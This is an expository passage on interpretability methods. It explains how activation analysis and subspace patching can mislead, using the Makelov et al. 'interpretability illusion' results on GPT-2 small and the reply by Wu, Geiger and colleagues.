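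Some interpretability researchers object that studying activations on their own can reveal structure that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes the two numbers in each pair as if they were unrelated. Its activations will contain the curve, and PCA or an autoencoder may find it, even though the curve plays no part in the computation.

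Important directions can also be hard to find. For example, suppose a layer has ten hidden units and the next layer receives only their weighted sum, which approximates x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space then affects the output. The variance of the units doesn't identify this direction, but the output weights do, as does the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden units. This is a reason to use gradients when choosing a subspace.

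Fitting dynamics uses the next state as well as the current one, but the fitted model can still include structure that the network doesn't use. If a layer only rotates two coordinates, any curve they trace carries over to the next layer, and a model of both layers will include it. A fitted rule can also rely on a coordinate with no causal effect. Suppose x′ = x, and a second coordinate y has a correlation of 0.9 with x in the recorded texts. A linear model given only y predicts x′ with an R² of 0.81, even though changing y in the network would not change x′. The model would fail on texts where x and y were unrelated.

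Defenders of activation-based methods reply that activations are a sensible place to start because they contain the information the later layers need, and that researchers can check afterwards which patterns affect the output. A description may also be useful to people even if it divides the information differently from how the network does. Critics answer that the raw coordinates contain all the same information, and that the main task is working out how the network uses it.

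The objection matters little for forecasting on similar texts, where any reliable correlation helps. It matters much more if the researcher presents the fitted matrix as an explanation of how the network works. Supporting that claim requires interventions, which have their own problems.

### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

The usual intervention on a direction v is a patch, which replaces a state's coordinate along v with the coordinate from another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

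Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The output therefore always equals the value of the third unit.

An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If we patch the state for input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, using the coordinate from the state for input 5, we get (3, 2, 1). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, or 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the third unit instead. The patch changes the output because the direction combines the first unit, which differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is 0 for both inputs.

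Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. Each prompt introduced two people, such as Mary and John, then had John hand something over and stopped before the recipient's name. The model should choose Mary. They trained a direction to make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order, and tested it on new names and sentence templates. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

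| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in a feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of that layer's hidden activations | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
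| The whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no influence on the output by itself. The layer's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

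In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. A network's normal activations can vary along directions that later weights partly ignore, so a real representation may also have an ignored part. In the copying network, the direction of the third unit does carry the signal, but when they remove its ignored part, patching gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the correct direction.

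Their figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length 1. If its length is restored to 1, as a standard patch requires, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden units. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' criticism for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating the hidden units would swap the directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward layer with the residual stream.

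Wu and colleagues also argue that the feed-forward patch mostly failed, because the patched model chose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already cautioned against relying on that rate in their original paper, because several parts of a network often share a task, and three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

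The most convincing evidence for a dormant pathway is that replacing all of the layer's hidden activations did not reduce the preference. This result doesn't depend on how we divide the direction. The main alternative explanation is that two parts of the layer both carry the name order and normally cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Interventions in the residual stream are less prone to this problem, because every update at a token position passes through it. But the trained direction still had a larger effect than replacing the whole state, so it may have produced combinations of coordinates that are rare in normal use. A researcher who changes a state within a fitted subspace should therefore also replace the whole state for comparison, and check that the altered states lie within the range of real ones.
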